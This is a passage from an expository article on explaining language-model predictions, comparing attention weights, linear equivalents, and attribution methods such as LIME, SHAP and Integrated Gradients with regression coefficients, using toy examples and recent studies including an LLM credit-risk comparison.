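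A statistician could account for all four scores in the table by adding a product term, as in the loan model with missed payments and debt. Here the term would be −3.5 and apply only when both words are present. But twenty words that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, and each combination might need its own term. Differences in word order could require even more terms.

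A neural network doesn't store a separate term for every combination. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. With "good" and "not" equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, a single such neuron reproduces the table:

score = 2 × good − 0.5 × not − 3.5 × max(0, good + not − 1)

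The last term is zero unless both words are present, so the effect of "good" depends on "not" even though every number in the formula is fixed. GPT-3 has 49,152 feedforward neurons in each of its 96 blocks, about 4.7 million in total, and those in later blocks work on what earlier blocks produced.

Feedforward steps process each position separately, so attention first has to move information about "not" to the position of "good". For every position, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a raw score, and softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights that add up to one. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to the list at the position that supplied the query. "Not" therefore contributes its value multiplied by a weight that depends on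 the word receiving it.

A token's weight also depends on all the other tokens the position can draw on. Two tokens with equal raw scores get a weight of 0.5 each. If a third token joins them with a raw score higher by 1, it gets 0.58 and the other two fall to 0.21 each, even though their raw scores haven't changed.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a transformer cannot give every word a fixed weight and add the weights up, except in trivial cases. If a text consists of "perfect" repeated several times, each repetition moves an additive model's score by the same amount. But attention takes a weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent the words, and the average of identical lists is the same however many there are. The transformer's output therefore stays the same too, and adding layers doesn't change this.

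The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers use, which could in principle let a model count the repetitions. So Leemann and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with positions included, on artificial texts whose log-odds were sums of fixed word weights. The models' output hardly changed when "perfect" was repeated many times. Simpler networks without attention learned the sums fairly well.

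Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two numbers instead of one, a value (its effect when it stands alone) and an importance (which sets its share of a weighted average). When they removed up to ten random words from a text, their method predicted the model's new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But two numbers per word can't reproduce the toy table either. The values would have to be 2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", and a weighted average of those can't be as low as the table's −2.

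Real reviews contain the same pattern. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) discusses a film review containing the phrase "very little positive", which a model classified as negative. Several methods for scoring words picked out "positive" without "very little", which makes the classification look like a mistake.

### Does knowing every parameter make the model transparent?

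Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect all its parameters and calculations, so one could argue that it is as transparent as a regression.

The parameters determine the model's output for any prompt, but most of them are weights on activations, and none gives a word's effect in every context. A coefficient tells you in advance how removing "good" would change the output, whereas with a language model you have to run it again without the word. A person also couldn't follow the calculation, which was Lipton's strictest test of understanding a model. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, which would take about 5,500 years at one multiplication per second.

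Perhaps only a few parameters matter for any one prediction, and an explanation could leave out the rest. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse or Dense?* on 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections that carry lists of numbers from one step to the next. For 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, they kept only the connections with the largest numbers, set the others to zero, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

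The error fell roughly in a straight line as more of the network was restored. If a few connections accounted for most of the output, the error would have dropped steeply once those were restored. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, about 30% of the connections were usually enough to recover the most likely token, but not the full set of probabilities. So explaining why "dog" came first may require much less of the network than explaining why "dog" had 40% and "cat" 30%.

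The share also varied widely between passages. Rarer words required more of the network, and a longer context reduced the share in three of the five models tested for this. The passages that required a larger share tended to be the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.48.

These figures probably overstate how much of the network is necessary. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of choosing connections might find smaller sets, and that setting connections to zero can put the model in states that never arise in normal use. Large numbers also aren't always the important ones. Still, the results make it risky to assume a short list of parts will account for a whole prediction.

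### An exact linear system for one prediction

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) poses a more serious challenge by showing how to rewrite a single prediction as a sum of contributions from the input tokens. The sum matches the model's final list of numbers with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is about as exact as computer arithmetic allows. Golden demonstrated this on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

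The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in these models multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. One such step, called Swish, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If one freezes the 0.88, the step becomes 0.88 × x, which is linear and still gives 1.76 at x = 2. Golden does the same with the attention weights and with the rescaling of activations between steps. Once all of these have the values they took for a particular prompt, the whole model is linear:

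output list = J₀ × x₀ + J₁ × x₁ + … + Jₖ × xₖ

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers the model looks up for token i, and Jᵢ is a matrix (a table of numbers) that turns this list into the token's share of the output. Multiplying each share by W_y splits the logit of y among the tokens in the same way. For a prompt of eight tokens, the calculation takes 10 to 20 seconds.

The frozen numbers are right only for the prompt they came from, although they look much like a table of coefficients and contributions. At x = −2, the frozen Swish step gives −1.76, while the real one gives −0.24. Golden reports that the matrices differ for every sequence and become "extremely different" even a short distance away. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), illustrates this with a model that writes "The 2019" starting from only a beginning-of-text marker.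 The matrix for that marker changes each time the text grows, even though the marker stays the same.

Golden replies that prompts contain only real tokens, so there is no obvious need to know what happens in the space between them. That is fair, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know how a different real word would have changed the output. Changing a word makes a new sequence, and the matrices computed for the original sequence no longer apply to it.

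A score can also be divided among the words in more than one way and still add up exactly. The score of −2 for "not good" could consist of 2 for "good" and −4 for "not", or of −1.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". Both sums are exact, but "good" raises the score only in the first. In Golden's method, the choice of what to freeze determines the division. The method also implies a baseline in which a token's list is all zeros, and no actual word has such a list.

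For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", along with likely next words such as "most" and "only". In a small pilot, Golden took a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" and used it to alter a model's activations on "Here is a painting of the". The model continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. So a matrix from one prompt can recognizably affect the output for another, even though it doesn't predict that output.

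*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) found that a linear model with only 32 dimensions could reproduce, almost perfectly, how sensitive GPT-2-large's output was to small additions to the activations at each layer. The match was closer for larger models in the GPT-2 family. This linear model also holds only within a given context, and it describes the effects of changing activations rather than words.

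### Attention weights as coefficients

Attention weights look like an explanation because they are positive, they add up to one, and there is one for every token. Researchers used to display them as colored highlights over a text to show which words a model had relied on.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in an older kind of network, which reads a text in both directions and then applies a single attention step. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither expectation held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting each word was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. In one negative review, most of the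 attention was on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" instead without changing the model's predicted probability that the review was negative.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and treated each weight as if it could vary by itself. Weights that the trained model would never produce reveal little about the weights it does produce. They also argued that attention might offer *an* explanation without being the only one. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute weights didn't perform as reliably as the learned ones.

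A simpler network that Jain and Wallace also tested helps to explain the disagreement. In it, the list at each position depended only on the word there, so a weight on a position was a weight on a word. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and a measure of how strongly the output responds to each word was about 0.65 in this network, compared with 0.37 in the more complex one. In the more complex network, the list at "waste" already contains information about its neighbors, so moving attention to "was" may not lose much. Transformers make this problem worse because they mix information between positions in every block. They also have many sets of attention weights. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with 24 parallel attention calculations each, or 672 sets for every token.

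Recent work on language models suggests that high attention can identify words that help preserve a model's output, but does not reliably identify the words whose removal would change it most. Huang and Chan compared methods for scoring words on Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they kept mostly the words with high attention in the last layer, the outputs stayed closer to the originals than when they kept randomly chosen words, and nearly as close as with the best method. When they removed the high-attention words instead, the outputs changed about as much as when they removed words chosen at random.

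Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. They got slightly worse in the larger Llama, and the effects in a fourth model roughly canceled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without showing what causes its output. Their evidence is somewhat limited, because they ran each Llama model with only two random seeds and confirmed the rise in attention between tokens five positions apart, not over the longer distances where they measured the predictions.

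Few researchers now use attention alone to explain a model's output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) says its direct use is still debated and looks at ways to build it into other methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, treats attention as a partial explanation, but also deletes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. That seems the right way to use attention, because it suggests which sentences may have mattered and deleting them tests whether they did.

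### The five properties in a single prediction

The previous section listed five properties that make a coefficient a good explanation. The coefficients of a bag-of-words model have all five, at least in principle. For one prediction by a transformer, the two nearest equivalents are the coefficients in the output layer and Golden's linear system.

| Property | Bag-of-words model | Output layer | Equivalent linear system |
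|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to rounding |
| Predicts the effect of changing a word | Yes | No, because h changes | No, because the matrices change |
| Same for every context | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attaches to things people can name | Yes | No | Yes, to tokens |
| Comes with an estimate of uncertainty | In principle | No | No |

The output layer's weights are fixed, but they apply to hidden dimensions that have no names. The linear system does assign numbers to named tokens, but those numbers change with the prompt. A word's coefficient could be used to predict the effect of changing the prompt only if it were a fixed number tied to that word.

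The last row is easy to misread because a language model produces probabilities. When it gives "dog" 40%, the 40% is uncertainty about the next token, not about a coefficient. Estimating a standard error by resampling would mean training the model many times on different samples of text, which is hardly feasible for a model this large. Even then, one couldn't simply compare the runs entry by entry, since the same feature might lie along a different direction in each.

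Running the model again without a word measures that word's effect on one prediction. In the toy example, removing "good" from "not good" raises the score by 1.5. That result is correct for this text, but removing "good" from another sentence could lower the score.

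## Can importance scores for the words in a prompt replace coefficients?

Several methods go beyond deleting a single word and give every word in the prompt a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to the output. Although attributions resemble the contributions in the loan table, a word with a positive attribution may not have pushed the output up, even when the method calculated the score correctly.

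### Four methods and two words

Here the output is a single number f, such as the logit of one token. The toy sentiment score from the previous section, which is small enough to work by hand, gives −2 to "not good", 2 to "good", −0.5 to "not" and 0 to an empty text.

The simplest method, word removal or occlusion, compares the output with and without a word:

score of word j = f(all words) − f(all words except j)

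"Good" gets −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5, and "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4. The scores add up to −5.5, although the output is only −2, because each score includes the full interaction between the two words. Removing one word at a time can also overlook words that matter. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", deleting either one may change nothing, so both would score zero.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many versions of the prompt with different words missing, then fits a linear regression to the outputs. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

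Σ w(z) × (β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₚzₚ − f(z))²

The sum runs over the versions z, and zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight w(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. Many implementations also penalize large coefficients. If all four toy texts have equal weight, the coefficient of "good" is +0.25. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the coefficient is −0.33. So the user's choice of weights can determine whether "good" appears to help or hurt.

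Some companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text without probabilities. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME for these models. The method measures how much the meaning of the reply changes after each edit to the prompt, then fits the regression to those measurements.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order:

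φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

Here p is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set S of words that excludes j. Two words have only two orders. "Good" adds 2 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes after "not", averaging +0.25. "Not" adds −0.5 when it comes first and −4 when it comes second, averaging −2.25. The two scores add up to −2. Longer prompts have too many combinations of words to run them all, so the software samples some of the orders.

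Integrated Gradients works on the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and requires access to the model's internals. It starts from a baseline b, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the slope of the output along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The neuron formula from the previous section reproduces the toy scores with the term −3.5 × max(0, good + not − 1). Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for "good" is 2 in the first half and −1.5 in the second, so "good" again gets +0.25. Replacing that term with −3.5 × good × not² gives the same scores to all four texts, but Integrated Gradients then gives "good" +0.83. The two formulas differ only at points that match no text, such as half a "good" and half a "not".

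| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum, with any intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word removal | −1.5 | −4 | −5.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | +0.25 | −2.25 | −1.13 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | −0.33 | −2.83 | −1.61 |
| SHAP | +0.25 | −2.25 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, neuron formula | +0.25 | −2.25 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, formula with not² | +0.83 | −2.83 | −2 |

All these methods would agree on the loan model, leaving aside LIME's optional penalty. With no missed payments as the baseline, each would give two missed payments a score of +1.6, because the effect of a missed payment doesn't depend on anything else. The methods disagree about "good" because its effect depends on "not".

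### A positive score for a word that lowers the output

Deleting "good" raises the output from −2 to −0.5, although the word's SHAP score of +0.25 seems to imply that deleting it would lower the output. The score is an average of two effects. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the output by 2, while adding it after "not" lowers the output by 1.5. Only the second effect is relevant to someone asking about this sentence.

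A score of zero can mislead in the same way. If "good" by itself added only 1.5, the rise and fall it causes would cancel out, and SHAP would give zero to a word that matters in both texts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

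Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem applies to any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and the model's average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model.

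Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Call the rate of correct answers that the test can guarantee for every model where the output rises its specificity, and the rate it can guarantee where the output falls its sensitivity. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so the importance scores can't guarantee better results than guessing.

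An input's importance score may not show how a small change in that input would affect the output, even in a model with only one input. Completeness requires the score in such a model to equal f(x) − f(baseline). Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 0.4 and the baseline is zero. In one model, the log-odds of default rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's ratio. In another, they rise from 0 to 2 at a ratio of 0.2, then fall to 1 at 0.4 and keep falling. The debt ratio gets a score of +1 in both models, but paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the first and raise it in the second.

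The proof extends this example. Whatever the model does near the applicant, we can change the function elsewhere so that the baseline produces any score we choose. Linearity lets us do this for one input at a time in a model with many inputs.

The theorem requires that the input can vary over a range around its actual value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any local behavior with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Many neural networks meet this condition, but linear regressions do not. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the result also extends to inputs that can take only a limited number of values, as long as there are more than a few. Each word in the toy table is only present or absent, so "not good" illustrates the problem but is not strictly a case of the theorem.

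The guarantee also has to cover every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce. To check whether attributions are more reliable for trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so it is still unknown how often the scores are misleading for language models.

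Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs it concerns. One extra run is enough to find out what would happen without "good". Broader questions take more runs. In their example, the question is whether an image model depends on ten particular pixels, given that its output can't change too steeply. A test with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting such a dependence needs about 20,000 runs.

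### What replaces a missing word?

Even the question about "good" is not fully defined, because there are several ways to remove a word. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "film" doesn't. LIME and SHAP also use versions with many words missing, such as "The not". Few texts like that appear in a language model's training data, so its output may change because the text is strange rather than because a particular word is missing. Huang and Chan warn that predictions for such texts may reveal little about how the model processed the full sentence.

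Replacing the word with zeros or a blank symbol keeps the text the same length, but most language models were not trained on such inputs either. Models trained with masked inputs are an exception. Replacing the word with a real one gives a natural sentence, but the effect measured depends on the word chosen, just as the main reason for refusing the loan applicant depended on the comparison group. Changing "good" to "bad" measures a different effect from changing it to "great".

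In May 2026, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, proposed averaging over all possible replacements, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the word at position j is

Aⱼ = log [P(r | p) / Σᵥ P(r | p with v at j) × P(v at j | rest of p)]

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. A language model predicts only forwards, so it doesn't directly provide the probability of v given the words on both sides. Bayes' rule supplies it, by multiplying the probability of v given the words before it by the probability of the later words given v, and rescaling so that the results add up to one.

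Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" 90% of the time. Given the rest of the prompt, "Texas" might have a probability of 2%, and the other words that could take its place might lead to "Austin" 1% of the time on average. The denominator is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.028, and "Texas" scores log(0.9 / 0.028), or about 3.5. The word "of" might have a probability of 99% given the rest of the prompt. It would then score only 0.004, even if every alternative cut the probability of "Austin" to 50%.

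Replacing words avoids broken sentences, but it measures something different from removing them. If a review begins "I hated it" and goes on to say that the film was "not good", the rest of the text may make "not" easy to guess. "Not" would then score close to zero, even if changing it would reverse the model's verdict. The method also needs about a million runs for a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, although Shilpika and colleagues suggest that considering only the most likely replacements would reduce this.

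In one case the scores helped fix a prompt. A small Llama model read a text labeled "Passage" about the Cassini space probe, followed by a question about when the probe was launched, and gave a muddled reply. The second token of "Passage", "age", had a negative score, meaning that likely replacements would have made the reply more probable. One of these replacements was "entence", as in "Sentence". The model clearly answered 1997 when the label was changed to "Sentence", and changing it to "Passentence" worked just as well.

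### Does any method win consistently?

Nobody knows the true importance of each word, so researchers test importance scores by changing the text. If the scores are accurate, the output should stay about the same when researchers keep mostly the high-scoring words (sufficiency) and change a lot when they remove those words (comprehensiveness). Two popular versions of these tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, use the scores as probabilities. In Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text.

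In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed that these tests favor methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several standard methods kept about 20. The random scores beat all six established methods tested on Soft-NS, simply because they left more of the review in place.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep about 36%. The words' ranking by importance stays the same.

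Their comparison of attention with seven other methods, mentioned in the previous section, used these corrected tests on a Llama and a Mistral model. No method was clearly best at sufficiency, and most beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Their method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for comprehensiveness on both models. It scored 0.919 on one model, compared with 0.779 for random scores, but only 0.520 compared with 0.499 on the other, where three established methods did no better than random.

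The most impressive recent results come from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, published in April. HETA combines three measurements for each input token:

score = M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × I)

M is the token's share of the information that attention carries to the position of the prediction. S measures how sharply the slope of the output changes as the numbers that represent the token change, which can reveal an effect even where the slope is zero. I measures how much masking the token changes the next-token probabilities.

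HETA outperformed the other methods in every faithfulness comparison that Pramanik and colleagues report, often by a wide margin. It scored 10.3 on Soft-NC in a test of long-range connections between words with GPT-J, while the next best method scored 2.05. The researchers also built 2,000 texts that each combined part of a story with a science passage containing the answer to a question. HETA put more of its attribution on the relevant science words than any other method.

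These wins may be smaller than reported. The faithfulness comparisons use Soft-NC and Soft-NS without correcting for the number of words kept. HETA's third measurement is an effect of masking, so the method partly includes what the test measures. The score for the mixed texts is also puzzling. Pramanik and colleagues define it as the attribution on the science evidence minus the attribution on the story, with attributions across the whole text adding up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result can't exceed 1 under that definition, yet they report 4.80 for GPT-J.

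Shilpika and colleagues used other tests, on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and only seven prompts. They describe their method as better than or close to five alternatives in most cases. No method has consistently performed best across independent tests. Each of the three papers introduces a method that does well in its own evaluation, and none compares all three methods under the same conditions.

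### A regression over many prompts

A different approach is to build many prompts from the same parts and fit one regression to the results. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) applied it to the query "3+2=" in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. Before the query, they placed one of seven short texts, mostly instructions, or none. They also varied which of ten worked examples, five correct and five wrong, each prompt included. That made 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts, and they ran all of them on both Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

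For each prompt, they divided the probability of "5" as the next token by its probability after the query alone, which was 38% for Mistral and 22% for GPT-OSS. They then fitted

ratio = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇ + error

where each x is 1 if the prompt contains that part and 0 if it doesn't. The regression explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 77% for GPT-OSS. Some of the coefficients were:

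| Part of the prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.604 | 3.324 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.069 | −2.929 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.228 | 0.127 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

For Mistral, adding the wrong example "2+2=3" lowered the ratio by 0.586 on average, which corresponds to a drop of about 22 percentage points in the probability of "5". For GPT-OSS, the instruction to pretend to be a math expert lowered that probability by about 67 points, slightly more than the instruction to ignore what came next.

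This approach recovers more of a coefficient's properties than scores for a single prompt do. Each coefficient belongs to a part of the prompt that anyone can read, and it is the same for all 8,192 prompts. The coefficients also predict the average effect of adding a part without another run of the model. Because the researchers chose parts that could be left out, every version is a fairly natural prompt, which largely avoids the baseline problem.

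But the contributions no longer add up exactly for each prompt, and the error can be large. For the query alone, the ratio is 1 by definition, but the regression predicts 1.604 for Mistral and 3.324 for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS prediction implies a probability of 73% for "5", when the actual probability is 22%. Most of the prompts contain several examples, so the fit can be poor for a prompt with none.

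Interactions between examples account for part of the error. When Lauziere and colleagues selected terms for combinations of examples, the pair "1+0=2" and "2+2=3" had a coefficient of +0.574 for Mistral, so the two wrong examples together did less harm than their separate coefficients suggest. They also fitted a model that started with 393 terms, including combinations of up to four examples, and used the lasso to drop the less useful ones. The resulting models had 126 terms for Mistral and 200 for GPT-OSS, far too many to read at a glance, and still left about 15% and 20% of the variation unexplained.

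Lauziere and colleagues ran every possible combination and recorded probabilities rather than random draws, so the regression's errors come mainly from interactions it leaves out, not from sampling. The coefficients' p-values therefore don't measure the same kind of uncertainty as a lender's standard errors. The coefficients also don't show what would happen with a different query or a differently worded instruction. Someone who wants to know why the model gave "5" a certain probability after one particular prompt gets an average over thousands of other prompts, which has the same weakness as SHAP's +0.25 for "good".

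### Language models and loan applications

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) studies a real counterpart to the loan example. It compares three language models with LightGBM, a program that builds boosted trees. The data were about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 inputs each. LightGBM trained on 80% of the loans. The language models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, were not trained on these loans. Each was given an application as a list of named values and output a probability of full repayment.

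The researchers measured how often each model gave a randomly chosen repaid loan a higher probability of repayment than a randomly chosen default. Guessing would score 0.5. LightGBM scored 0.73, and the language models Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61. Averaging LightGBM's predictions with Gemma's gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. The language models were small and dated from 2024, so the gap may not hold for current ones.

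To see which inputs mattered, AlMarri and colleagues calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. Each loan took about 440 calls to the model, even though they sampled only four orders of the 21 inputs. Many of the important inputs were the same across models, but their ranking differed. LightGBM relied most on the loan's sub-grade, such as B3, while all three language models relied most on its grade, such as B. That difference may mean little, because the sub-grade contains the grade and a model can use either. The models differed more clearly on the length of the loan, which was the third most important input for LightGBM but had almost no effect in Gemma or Qwen.

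Higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in all three language models. The language models' direction seems more natural, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM also had the grade and sub-grade, which carry much of the same information as the interest rate, so the sign of its interest-rate effect may be as arbitrary as the signs of collinear coefficients. SHAP may make that sign even less reliable by combining inputs from different loans, such as a top grade with a very high interest rate, which rarely occur together in real applications.

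AlMarri and colleagues also asked the language models whether each input would help an application, hurt it or make no difference. All three replied that a higher debt-to-income ratio would hurt. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen were consistent with this, but Gemma's were positive at high debt ratios, which contradicted its explanation.

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that such explanations need independent checks before a lender relies on them. Their comparison supports this, though it covered general statements about an input rather than the reasons for one decision. SHAP values can't settle the disagreement about Gemma, because a positive value at a high debt ratio doesn't prove that more debt would raise the prediction. A more direct test would be to change only the debt ratio in the same applications and ask Gemma for the probability again.

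## What changes when the output is a whole text and not a single prediction?

When Gemma rates a loan application, the output is one probability, and changing the debt ratio raises or lowers it. Most replies from a language model are longer texts, in which each token the model samples becomes input for the tokens after it. Earlier parts of a reply can therefore cause later parts, and chance affects the final text.

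### Which output, and which causes?

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "The dog is black." into French, and the model replies "Le chien est noir." When the model predicts "noir", its context contains the English sentence and the words it has already written, "Le chien est". An explanation of "noir" could count only the user's words as causes, or the model's own words as well.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that importance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone settles five points, which together form an "attribution contract":

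1. The score is the number to explain, such as the logit of "noir" or its log-probability.
2. The conditioning is whatever stays fixed. Fixed words remain in the context but can't receive credit.
3. The output is the token or stretch of text to explain.
4. The process is the way the model generates text, such as from left to right.
5. The eligible features are the parts that can receive credit.

For autoregressive models, Nguyen describes three settings:

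| Setting | Output to explain | Held fixed | Eligible for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The whole reply | The prompt |

In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" in the local setting and to "black" in the prompt-conditioned one. Both results can be right, because the French words make a French adjective likely and "black" determines which one.

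Nguyen measured how much attribution a model's own words receive by running OLMoE, a small open model, on 120 questions from a public dataset. The model answered each question in at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. In the local setting, Integrated Gradients assigned 29% of the attribution to the tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (which holds standing instructions), and 36% to formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text.

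Some of the credit given to the model's own words belongs indirectly to the question, because the model generated those words in response to it. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the question mattered less than those words, and gives the example of a summary containing an invented fact. If most of the credit goes to the summary's own preceding words, a developer might decide that the source document had nothing to do with the error and change how the model samples tokens, even though the cause could be a confusing passage in the document.

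Holding the generated words fixed changed the ranking of prompt tokens as well as the totals. Only about 56% of the five highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63. Scoring by log-probability instead of probability also changed the ranking. A token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, but the rankings based on them had a correlation of only 0.47 because the two scores give different weights to the points along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. All these figures come from one attribution method and very short answers, so the 29% may not carry over to longer texts.

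An explanation can also hold fixed the decisions made inside the model. In each layer of OLMoE, a router sends every token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router keeps switching experts, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. With 200 steps along the path, the typical gap was 47% of that change. Freezing the router's choices reduced it to 17%. The ranking was still useful, because removing tokens in order of their scores reduced the output more than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens.

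### Tracing credit back to the prompt

Holding the model's own words fixed can hide part of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 3 apples and buys 2 more, and the model replies "3 + 2 = 5, so Tom has 5." If we delete the 3 from the prompt but keep the sum in the reply, the probability of the last "5" might fall only from 99% to 98%, because the model can still copy it from the sum. But without the 3, the probability of writing "3 + 2 = 5" in the first place might fall from 90% to 1%. The prompt-conditioned setting leaves out this second effect, because it measures only what the prompt contributes once the earlier words are given.

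*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method meant to recover the indirect effect. CAGE can use any technique that scores how much each earlier token or sentence influenced each generated one. It sets negative scores to zero, then rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated item add up to 1. Finally, it traces every path from the answer back to the prompt, multiplies the shares along each path, and adds up the results.

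Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one sentence of working and then an answer. The working gets 0.7 of its influence from A and 0.3 from B. The answer gets 0.1 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from the working.

share of A = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52

share of B = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48

Counting only direct influence would make B three times as important as A. Once the working is included, A is slightly ahead.

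Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama and two Qwen models with five scoring methods. One test used math problems mixed with irrelevant sentences. It measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains were very uneven: coverage rose from 0.20 to 0.46 for one method on the smaller Qwen model, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 for Integrated Gradients on the larger Llama model. An even spread of credit also scores well on this test, and chaining may produce one whether or not the model used the sentences evenly.

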